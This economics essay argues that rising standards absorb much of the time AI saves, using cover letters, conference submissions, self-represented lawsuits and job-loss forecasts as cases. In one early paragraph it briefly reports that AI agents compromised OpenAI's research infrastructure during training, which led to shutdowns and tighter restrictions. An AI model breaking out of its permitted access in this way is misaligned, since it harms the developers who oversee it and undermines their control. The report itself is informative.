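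The race between developers and attackers can eventually slow. A flaw stays fixed once everyone has installed the patch, so a thorough audit can leave attackers with less to find. Developers can also audit a program before its release, when attackers usually don't have access to it. Developers lose some of this advantage if they use AI to write new code faster than they can check it.

Faster attackers would also leave less time to install fixes. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in a programming language that millions of websites run on. The language's developers release a fix, but anyone who studies it can locate the flaw. If AI cuts the time attackers need to do this from weeks to hours, a website that used to install fixes once a month has to install this one the same day.

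In this example the fix is a real improvement because it removes a flaw that existed before anyone used AI to look for it. The faster schedule takes extra staff time but only keeps the website about as safe as it was when attackers worked more slowly.

AI agents can also create security work for the laboratories that build them. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

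In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The stricter rules therefore affected which models OpenAI trained far more than how much training it did.

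## Job applications, research papers and court filings

Job applicants face a relative standard, one that depends on what rivals deliver. Software is similar, in that the checking a program needs depends partly on how hard attackers search it for flaws. An employer with one vacancy hires whoever looks best, so a letter that would have won the job last year may lose to a better one this year. If a tool improves every application equally, the ranking stays much the same, but anyone who doesn't use the tool falls behind.

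### A contest between two applicants

A model that economists credit to Gordon Tullock shows how a contest can absorb a productivity gain. Two equally good applicants want a job that each values at 40 hours of work. Each decides how much work to put into a letter, measured in old-tool hours, and then:

chance of winning = own work ÷ (own work + rival's work)

Both applicants do best by spending 10 hours on the letter, a quarter of the 40 hours the job is worth to each of them. If one spent 11 hours while the other stayed at 10, that applicant's chance of getting the job would rise from 50% to 52.4%. The increase is worth 0.95 hours, less than the extra hour spent. Cutting back to 9 hours would save an hour but reduce the chance of getting the job by an amount worth 1.05 hours.

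Suppose two job applicants each spend 10 hours on a cover letter, and AI then doubles the work each can do in an hour. Each could now write the same letter in 5 hours, but if only one did so and the other still spent 10, the other would win two times out of three. So both keep spending 10 hours. Their letters contain twice as much work, and each applicant still has an even chance.

Small changes to the model give very different results:

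| Case | Applicants | Work per letter, in old-tool hours | Hours per applicant | Total hours | Absorption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | – |
| AI doubles work per hour | 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| AI, but work beyond 12 old-tool hours adds nothing | 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 20% |
| AI, but the employer gives letters less weight | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0% |
| AI, and two more people apply | 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 200% |

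Applicants save time if letters soon become as good as they can be. They also save time if employers stop caring so much about letters, as in the fourth case, where doubling the work in a letter improves its odds by only 41% instead of doubling them. But if letters take less work, more people may apply. Applicants then spend more time in total, even though each spends less, and the employer has twice as many letters to read.

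Total effort can also rise because AI makes a contest more equal. Suppose an applicant writing in a second language needs three hours to do what a native speaker does in one. Each then spends 7.5 hours, and the second-language writer wins only a quarter of the time. If AI lets both write equally fast, they have an even chance, but each spends 10 hours, so the contest takes five more hours in total.

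The model doesn't show whether the extra work is useful. A better research paper may help its readers even if a journal rejects it, while a cover letter is of little use once the employer has chosen someone.

### Cover letters as a signal

Employers can still learn something about an applicant from a cover letter. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, effort reveals ability when it is easier for able people. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a proposal tailored to it, while a weaker programmer may not think it worth the trouble.

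Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether AI has weakened this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital jobs. They analysed the 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored a large sample of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no marks for tailoring.

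Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers seem to have known this, since a proposal one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26. Clean English and a professional tone had no clear value unless the proposal was also tailored to the job.

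| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of a reputation one standard deviation better | $28 | $46 |
| Applications the employer considered, per job | 12 | 17 |

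The fall from $26 to $15 understates the change, because scores also became more spread out. The value of one extra point fell from about $9 to about $3. Among proposals written with the website's own AI writing tool, which arrived in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower, so a tailored proposal was no longer a sign of effort.

Applicants for an average job spent a combined 43 minutes or so applying before ChatGPT was released and about 68 minutes afterwards. Each application took less time, but the total rose because more people applied, as in the case in the model where two more people apply. The totals are rough because Galdin and Silbert could time only about 70% of applications. AI also may not be the only reason that more people applied.

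Employers read more proposals but a smaller share of them, and gave more weight to a worker's record on the website. That is sensible, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, who sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before.

To estimate the damage from losing the signal altogether, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which workers compete only on price and their visible record. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market has not changed that much, since employers still pay something for a good proposal. The share of jobs that workers completed also barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps employers found other ways to choose, or AI helped weaker programmers finish the work.

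Findings about proposals that take about a minute to write may also apply poorly to permanent jobs, where employers can interview applicants. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that another study of a similar market contradicts the signalling explanation. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that many companies now use AI to screen job candidates initially, and some let it conduct the first interview.

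### More papers and less informative prose

Researchers compete to publish in journals and conferences, and employers often count their publications. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The study looked for word patterns typical of AI in the abstracts and treated an author as an AI user from the first paper that showed them. Compared with similar non-users, these authors then produced 36% more papers in a repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in one for biology and 60% more in one for the social sciences.

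AI probably caused only part of these increases. An author could count as a user only by posting a paper, so the recorded start of AI use would tend to coincide with a busy period. Authors who were about to write more may also have been keener to try the tools. However, the data end in mid-2024, and later models can do far more of the research itself.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing had stopped being a sign of good research. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to have been peer-reviewed and published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An editor who used polished prose to decide which papers deserved a careful reading would now often choose badly.

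None of this shows that readers have come to expect more from a paper. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued after 2022 with little sign of a break. The average paper gained tables and figures fairly steadily over the decade. In computer science, the share of papers with eight or more standard sections rose from 5% to 30%, but that trend also began long before ChatGPT. The number of references may be an exception, since it has grown faster in health and life sciences in recent years. So if the standard for a paper is rising, AI has so far had little visible effect on the pace, though counts of tables and sections don't measure their quality.

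AI can improve the research as well as the prose. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials in which authors got AI feedback on their papers at two 2026 conferences, STOC and ICML. Among theory-paper authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Fixing a hole in a proof takes up some of the time AI saves, but it is useful work because readers get a sounder paper regardless of which papers are accepted.

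### STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in early November 2026. If the conference accepts as many papers as before, a paper's chance of acceptance has roughly halved.

Submissions to other conferences have grown quickly too. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, both theory conferences, and a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year at ICLR. ICLR's organisers point out that much of the growth in machine learning predates capable AI tools. That explanation works less well for STOC, where submissions had been flat.

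STOC's organising committee says AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. The committee worries about the number and quality of papers, and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Its new rules limit each author to five submissions, make the papers public and remove anonymity. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The list of 1,665 papers dates from before the video deadline, so the final number may be lower.

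The video is an attempt to create a new signal in Spence's sense. Someone who understands a proof can explain it easily, while someone who got it from a few prompts would first have to learn it. A submission fee would not separate the two, because both would pay the same amount. Making the video uses up some of the time that AI saved honest authors. The recordings total between 555 and 830 hours, although the 99 committee members don't have to watch them.

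In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects the video to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worries that it will disadvantage authors who aren't native English speakers. He also thinks the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisors are on many papers.

The limit did not keep submissions near their old level. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received more than 1,600. The limit may still have prevented a larger increase, since nobody knows how many papers authors would have submitted under the old rules.

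ICLR's limits probably affect even fewer people. It caps each author at 20 papers, which fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. A stricter rule allows each author only one paper without a co-author or lead author who is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by people on its reviewing committee. But some were excellent, and the organisers admit that the rule gives newcomers a reason to offer established researchers credit for work they didn't do.

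### Lawsuits without lawyers

AI has made it easier to go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%, and the number of these cases rose to 41,490, from an average of about 23,200 a year before ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 by May, a faster pace than in 2025.

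Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. In fields such as patents, which need sustained expertise, the share of people without lawyers hardly changed. The number of cases with lawyers didn't decline, so many of the new cases probably come from people who would not otherwise have sued.

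Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged 1% of the 2023 complaints and 18% of those from early 2026. It had flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain the increase.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the rise in filings. Shah and Levy agree that their evidence is descriptive, because everyone got access to AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, finds a similar increase across 2.8 million filings, but a second count of federal cases doesn't establish the cause either. Still, the timing, the types of case and the AI-written complaints together make it likely that AI caused a good part of the growth.

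Each case also involves more paperwork. Courts keep a log of every motion, response, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party had 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Cases with lawyers on both sides had 22.5, up from 18.2. The increase in entries per case and the growth in cases together raised the number of entries per court from self-represented cases by 158%.

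Cases with lawyers probably added more to the courts' total paperwork than cases without them, although people without lawyers attract most of the attention. If the entries per case are typical of the whole country, total entries rose by about two-fifths, and cases with lawyers on both sides account for around two-thirds of the increase. Their share is larger because there are far more of them, even though entries rose less in each case.

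The extra paperwork hasn't noticeably changed the results. Cases take about as long as before. Among self-represented cases that finish within 180 days, judges still dismiss about 60%, and the self-represented side clearly wins fewer than 1%. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes. So far, this resembles the two applicants who write longer letters for the same chance of a job, but lawyers may also be raising valid points they once lacked time for.

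Nobody has shown how much longer judges are working. The number of docket entries doesn't measure this, because a two-line notice and a complicated motion each count as one entry, and court staff handle some of both. If cases take as long as before but contain more documents, judges and their staff must be working more, working faster or reading less carefully.

### Who gains, and who has to read it all

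For many people, the old standard was a barrier that had little to do with the quality of their work or the strength of their claim. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI use was associated with the largest increases in output, between 43% and 89%, among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21 million abstracts and found that language changed most in those by scholars working in non-native English contexts. The paper suggests that AI helps these scholars meet the demands of English-language journals.

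AI has also helped people without lawyers gain access to court. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a man named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training. He and his son used AI to draft and file their own lawsuits, and he calls it "a game changer".

More people are now suing, so more can benefit even if the success rate stays the same. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those people presumably got money or another remedy they would once have gone without. Over the same period, the number that judges dismissed rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. For each additional settlement, judges had to deal with about two and a half additional dismissals, and defendants had to answer many of those claims.

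AI-assisted submissions often make more work for the people who have to read them. Someone who sends a colleague "workslop" creates the same problem within a firm. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one journal editor reports substantial growth in submissions and thinks AI probably contributed. Another sees more incoherent papers but can't tell whether AI is the cause. Editors also receive unusually long reviews that may be AI-written and take more time to read. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, after AI helped push them to five times the usual number.

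Readers can use AI as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AI conference AAAI, whose submissions doubled to more than 30,000 for 2026, added an official AI review to each paper's first round, alongside at least two human reviews. Some reviewers use AI without being asked to. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference. AI reviews save readers time, but if authors can run the same kind of AI reviewer on their drafts before submitting, passing its review will soon stop distinguishing one paper from another.

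When written work becomes less informative, gatekeepers can also use evidence that is harder to produce with AI. A group of theoretical computer scientists wants universities to judge job candidates on at most three works dated July 2026 or later, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand the work they submit. This would weaken the incentive to produce many papers, but it would still favour people who speak well under pressure, as STOC's video does. Employers and editors who rely more on reputation create a bigger obstacle for outsiders, including some who can now write as well as everyone else with AI's help.

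Federal courts have fewer options than conferences. They generally can't refuse to hear cases, only Congress can add judges, and current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. The courts already charge $405 to file a case, which hasn't prevented the surge, and a much higher fee would shut out people with little money whether or not their claims were good. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court.

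## What the cases imply for forecasts of job losses

The best-known forecast of how much labour technology would save is in Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. People might then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected some temporary unemployment because labour-saving discoveries were "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour".

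Ramey, who produced the housework estimates, and Neville Francis added up Americans' paid work, housework and schooling in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009). They found that by the mid-2000s output per hour was 5.6 times its 1930 level, while leisure had grown by only 3%.

The average worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to under 38 in 2005, but more people had jobs. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, reports that average paid work among men aged 25 to 54 fell from 50 hours a week to 37, while women of the same age added 18 hours. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 worked 18 hours less and spent the time at school. Only people over 65 gained a lot of leisure, about 14 hours a week.

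### How much rising wants explain

Part of Keynes's error was arithmetic. Ramey and Francis treat the four- to eightfold rise as a forecast of productivity, but Keynes applied it to living standards, and he expected a fifteen-hour week as well. A worker who goes from 45 hours a week to 15 while living four times as well must produce twelve times as much per hour. With the actual 5.6-fold gain, a worker living four times as well would still work 32 hours a week. So even if people had wanted no more than Keynes expected, they could not have had a fifteen-hour week by 2005, although his forecast was for 2030.

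Most of the gain went into more and better output, if the baseline is a constant standard of living. Ramey and Francis's figures imply that Americans aged 14 and over averaged about 29 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and 24 in 2005. Productivity rose 9.2-fold over that period, so in 2005 about 3 hours a week would have produced as much per person as in 1900. The absorption share is therefore (24 − 3) ÷ (29 − 3), or about 80%.

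Rising wants can't explain all of that 80%. A higher wage lets people afford more time off (the income effect), but it also makes each hour off cost more in lost pay (the substitution effect). Keynes expected the income effect to be stronger. Ramey and Francis conclude that the two roughly cancelled out, which could happen even if people's tastes never changed. They also suggest that work became less unpleasant, so people had less reason to escape it. Ramey adds that new products, especially medical technology that prolongs life, may have made people value purchases more. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors contributed.

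Keynes's forecast of more leisure looks more accurate when measured over a lifetime than over a working week. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculates that the hours of leisure and home production a British person could expect in a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. People live longer and spend far more years in retirement, and a forecaster who looked only at the working week would miss the resulting fall in lifetime work.

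### From AI exposure to lost jobs

Modern forecasters usually start with tasks. They estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, how much of that work firms will give it, and how much time this will save. They then convert the hours saved into jobs. For example, if AI could help with half of an occupation's work, firms use it for 40% of that half, and it cuts the time by 60%, the saving is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12% of all hours. In an occupation with a million workers, that is equivalent to 120,000 jobs.

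This calculation can hold standards fixed in several places. The list of tasks describes the job as it is now, so it leaves out work that people will add later. The time saving is usually measured by comparing the same task done with and without AI. Converting hours into jobs assumes that customers will want the same number of units at the same quality. If they want 8% more work in total, the occupation needs 0.88 × 1.08, or 95%, of its old hours, and the loss falls from 120,000 jobs to 50,000.

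Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will displace a much smaller share of jobs than the share of work hours it could automate. According to Fortune (2026), they estimate that AI could automate a quarter of American work hours and expect it to raise labour productivity by 15%. If output stayed fixed, firms would need 13% less labour. Using the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses, the economists forecast that AI will displace about half that share, 6–7% of jobs, while firms adopt it. They expect unemployment to peak only 0.6 percentage points higher, or about a million people, because the losses are spread over time and many displaced workers find other jobs.

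The historical relationship allows for some growth in demand and standards, but it doesn't separate them from everything else that saved jobs in the past. Forecasts based on it will mislead if AI can do more of the extra work than earlier machines could. Goldman Sachs has since raised its estimate to about 9% of workers, or 15 million over a decade, according to the Miami Herald. That would average 125,000 displaced workers a month. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs said AI was already reducing payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since many displaced workers find new jobs, but the forecast clearly requires AI's effect to grow a great deal.

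*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, gives a much larger figure. It warns that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, or about 60% of workers by Goldman's count of the workforce. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* reports that the staff, who worked for Senator Bernie Sanders, asked ChatGPT to predict the effects on particular industries. A chatbot's guess at how many jobs machines could replace is at best a rough measure of exposure. Even if AI is as capable as the estimate assumes, the figure is a poor forecast of employment because it doesn't measure how much more work customers would want once the work was cheaper.

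Large job losses are still conceivable. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). That forecast covers a much smaller group, and most of the five years are still to come.

*Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that automation could cut American demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the next decade, while economic growth and AI investment add more than 40 million. About 11 million workers, or 7% of the total, might need to change occupation, with a range from 6 million to 16 million.

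The McKinsey forecast doesn't hold output fixed, since it includes rising living standards as one source of new demand. But its net gain of 4 million jobs is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If growth created only three-quarters of the expected 40 million jobs, that gain would become a loss of 6 million.

Headlines often leave out this distinction between lost work and lost jobs. The Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* describes a forecast by JP Morgan, but the bank's analysts also thought AI was more likely to change existing roles than to eliminate whole jobs.

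### When higher standards preserve jobs

The earlier cases suggest what a forecaster would need to know about the extra work:

| Case | Did people want more or better? | Could they pay for it? | Who or what did most of the extra work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry, 1920s–2000s | Yes, larger loads | Yes, in their own time | The household, with machines | Time halved |
| Paperwork in New York firms | Yes, partly to match rivals | Yes | Office staff | Employment about level |
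| Bank tellers before 2010 | Yes, more branches | Yes | Tellers | Jobs roughly stable |
| Bank tellers since 2010 | Yes, banking from anywhere | Yes | Phones and machines | Over two-fifths of jobs gone |
| Telephone operators | Yes, far more calls | Yes | Automatic exchanges | Almost all jobs gone |
| Farming | Only a little more | Yes | Machines | From two in five workers to under 1% |
| Radiology, 2014–2023 | Yes, more detailed scans | Yes, mostly through insurers | Radiologists | 17% more radiologists |
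| Federal courts since ChatGPT | Yes, more filings | Not without Congress | Existing judges and staff | More documents per court |

Jobs survived where buyers valued the improvement, could afford it, and needed people to supply it. Farming lacked the demand, automatic telephone exchanges worked without operators, and the courts can't hire more judges.

These are only eight cases, and other things changed in all of them. In most, the growth in the number of units is clearer than the rise in the standard. The same conditions apply to both changes, however, because a second report and a longer report each require more work from a person or a machine.

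Work that nobody values, such as polishing a memo, can also fill hours, but a firm that needs to save money can drop it without losing customers. Jobs that depend on such work are probably the least secure.

A fixed budget limits how many jobs higher standards can save. Suppose a client pays $50,000 for a project that takes 1,000 hours at $50 an hour. AI halves the hours, and the client spends the savings on better work. At the same wage, $50,000 buys at most 1,000 hours of human labour, and fewer if the client also has to pay for the AI. For employment to grow, the client has to spend more, as British households did on light in the nineteenth century.

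### Who does the added work

Whether the added work needs people matters even more for AI than it did for earlier machines. Take a job that used to need 1,000 hours of human work. AI takes over half of it, leaving 500 hours for people. Standards then rise, so that the job contains as much work as 1,600 hours would have produced before AI. The people still do their original 500 hours, plus whatever AI leaves them of the added 600:

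human hours = 500 + 600 × (1 − AI's share of the added work)

| AI's share of the added work | Human hours | Absorption share | Total work needed to restore 1,000 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 60% | 2,000 hours |
| 90% | 560 | 12% | 6,000 hours |
| 100% | 500 | 0% | No amount is enough |

The standard rises by 60% in every row. If AI does half of the added work, the higher standard restores 300 of the 500 hours that people would have lost. If AI does 90%, the higher standard restores only 60 hours, and the job would have to grow to six times its original amount of work for people to work 1,000 hours again. If AI does all of the added work, customers get a much better product, but the higher standard restores none of the lost hours.

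A forecaster who holds the standard fixed will predict 500 hours, while one who extrapolates from typists or tellers might predict 800 or more. They could agree about what AI can do today and how much better customers will expect the work to be, and still differ by 60% on how much human labour the job will need.

Hardly anyone measures AI's share of the added work, but there is reason to think it will often be high. People tend to add work that has become easy, as Anthropic's engineers did with tests and documentation, and the easiest work to add is what AI can do almost alone.

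Checking AI's output can preserve some human work. Suppose AI does both its half of the original job and all 600 hours of the added work, and people must spend an hour checking every ten hours' worth of its output. Checking then takes 110 hours, so people work 610 hours instead of the 500 they would work without it.

AI can also take over more of the original job. If it eventually does 90% of all 1,600 hours, people are left with 160, regardless of how much of the added work they did at first. OpenAI's agents have improved so fast that holding AI's share at today's level for a decade is a bold assumption for a forecast.

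### Employment since ChatGPT

Payroll data show no widespread loss of jobs so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the American payroll company ADP up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

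The payroll figures are little evidence about higher standards, because they are compatible with those standards absorbing none of the time AI saves or all of it. By Americans' own estimates, generative AI was saving about 2% of all work hours by mid-2026. If every saved hour had turned into lost employment, total employment would be about 2% lower, which would be hard to detect in an economy that was growing for other reasons.

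Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed.

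The most relevant evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who sorted occupations by whether people using Claude for that work mostly handed it the task or worked on the task with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed over the task. In occupations where they mostly worked with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This is what one would expect if jobs survive when the extra work still needs people. But conversations with one chatbot are only a rough guide to a whole occupation, and the study doesn't measure the quality or amount of work in each job.

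Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations predates ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they adjust for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms, than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but 19% is a lot to attribute to a tool that saved most workers a few per cent of their time. Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later.

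Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little effect in the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

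The two American studies may both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a hospital job instead is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. That graduate may still be worse off. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% below its 2022 level, because employment in less exposed jobs grew. Fairlie and Wu's survey also has fewer people in each group, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

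The pattern is similar in Europe. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also finds that entry-level employment in exposed occupations is falling while total employment holds steady.

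The strongest evidence that adopting AI can reduce a firm's employment comes from Denmark. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms without AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others.

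That seems to contradict the Danish payroll study, which found no change in chatbot users' hours or pay. But that study followed people who already had jobs, so it would miss anyone firms never hired, and its data ended a year earlier. Even so, firms choose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they already planned to grow more slowly. Bonin and colleagues also find that the effect is too small to show up in national employment, and that adoption explains only about a quarter of the decline in exposed industries.

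### The Jevons argument and the reply

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) makes the optimists' argument that where AI helps workers, it lowers the cost of each unit of output, which can increase demand enough to raise employment. This is Jevons's argument about coal applied to labour. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026) complains that many people in the technology industry treat mass displacement as "an article of faith". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

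There is plenty of unmet demand. Patients wait hours for someone to read their scans, and most people who go to court alone would presumably prefer a good lawyer if they could afford one. If AI let each lawyer handle five times as many cases at a fifth of the price per case, and clients brought six times as many cases, the profession would need 20% more lawyers.

So far, though, Goldman's economists think the jobs that AI creates this way only partly offset those it replaces. They estimate a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over the year to April 2026, or roughly 190,000 in total. That is about 0.1% of the workforce, which is too small a loss to support forecasts of imminent collapse, though it doesn't refute the optimists' view of the long run either.

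Demand for better work does not necessarily create demand for workers. Keynes thought that people's desire to outdo one another "may indeed be insatiable", and the competition for jobs and publications suggests he was right. But insatiable wants guarantee only that there will be more work to do. A company that wants its accounts checked ten times as thoroughly may use AI agents to do it, and a client with six times as many legal questions may get all the answers from AI without speaking to a lawyer.

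Optimists have a stronger argument where the improvement is more human attention, because AI does almost none of the added work. A school that halves its class sizes needs more teachers, and a patient who wants a nurse to sit with them won't count a chatbot as an improvement.

Jobs of this kind may be plentiful but hard to move into. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, and most of the decline to be in office work, sales and transport. They estimate that only one in seven workers who have to switch could do so with little or no retraining, and that about 85% of growing jobs require some credential. A shortage of nurses does little to help a bookkeeper who loses her job to software if she needs three years to qualify.

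Goldman relies on the historical relationship between productivity gains and job displacement. In the past, people usually had to produce much of the extra output that followed a productivity gain, so that relationship already includes their work. If AI does most of the extra work this time, the same productivity gain will displace more people than the relationship predicts, even if standards rise as fast as they used to.

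## What the cases imply for the pace of AI-driven change

Higher standards affect how fast the economy changes as well as how many jobs survive. Suppose AI doubles the report-writing team's productivity, and the team spends the whole gain on better reports, still delivering 100 a year in the same hours. Some would say absorption has slowed change, because the team finishes no more reports than before. Others would say the improvement in quality is itself the change, and that official statistics miss it.

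Who is right depends on how much readers gain. If the new reports help them no more than the old ones did, the economy hasn't grown. If the new reports are twice as useful, the team's real output has doubled, although its accounts show no change. Both sides can also be partly right. If twice the work makes a report only 20% more useful, that 20% growth isn't counted in the statistics, but the team has gained only a fifth of what it could have by writing 200 reports of the old kind for readers who wanted them.

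### Counting a better report as growth

Suppose the team charges $500 a report, so clients spend $50,000 a year. To separate growth from inflation, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed product over time:

real output = spending ÷ price index

A report still costs $500, so without a quality adjustment the price index stays at 1 and real output stays at $50,000. But if the new report is twice as useful, clients now pay $250 for what used to cost them $500. Adjusting for quality lowers the index to 0.5 and doubles real output to $100,000. Hours haven't changed, so productivity doubles too.

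Statisticians can adjust for quality in computers because they can record speed and memory and estimate how much buyers pay for each. A report has no such list of features, and its length and the hours spent on it are poor guides to its usefulness. Gains are also hard to measure when quality is judged against what competitors produce. If every job applicant pays for a better cover letter, employers still fill the same vacancies, so counting the better letters as growth would overstate what people gained.

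American software may be a current example of quality improvements that economic statistics miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues suggest that software prices have risen partly because of new AI features. If customers pay 10% more for software that is 10% better, output has grown by 10%. Without a quality adjustment, the statistics record the same sales as 10% inflation and no growth.

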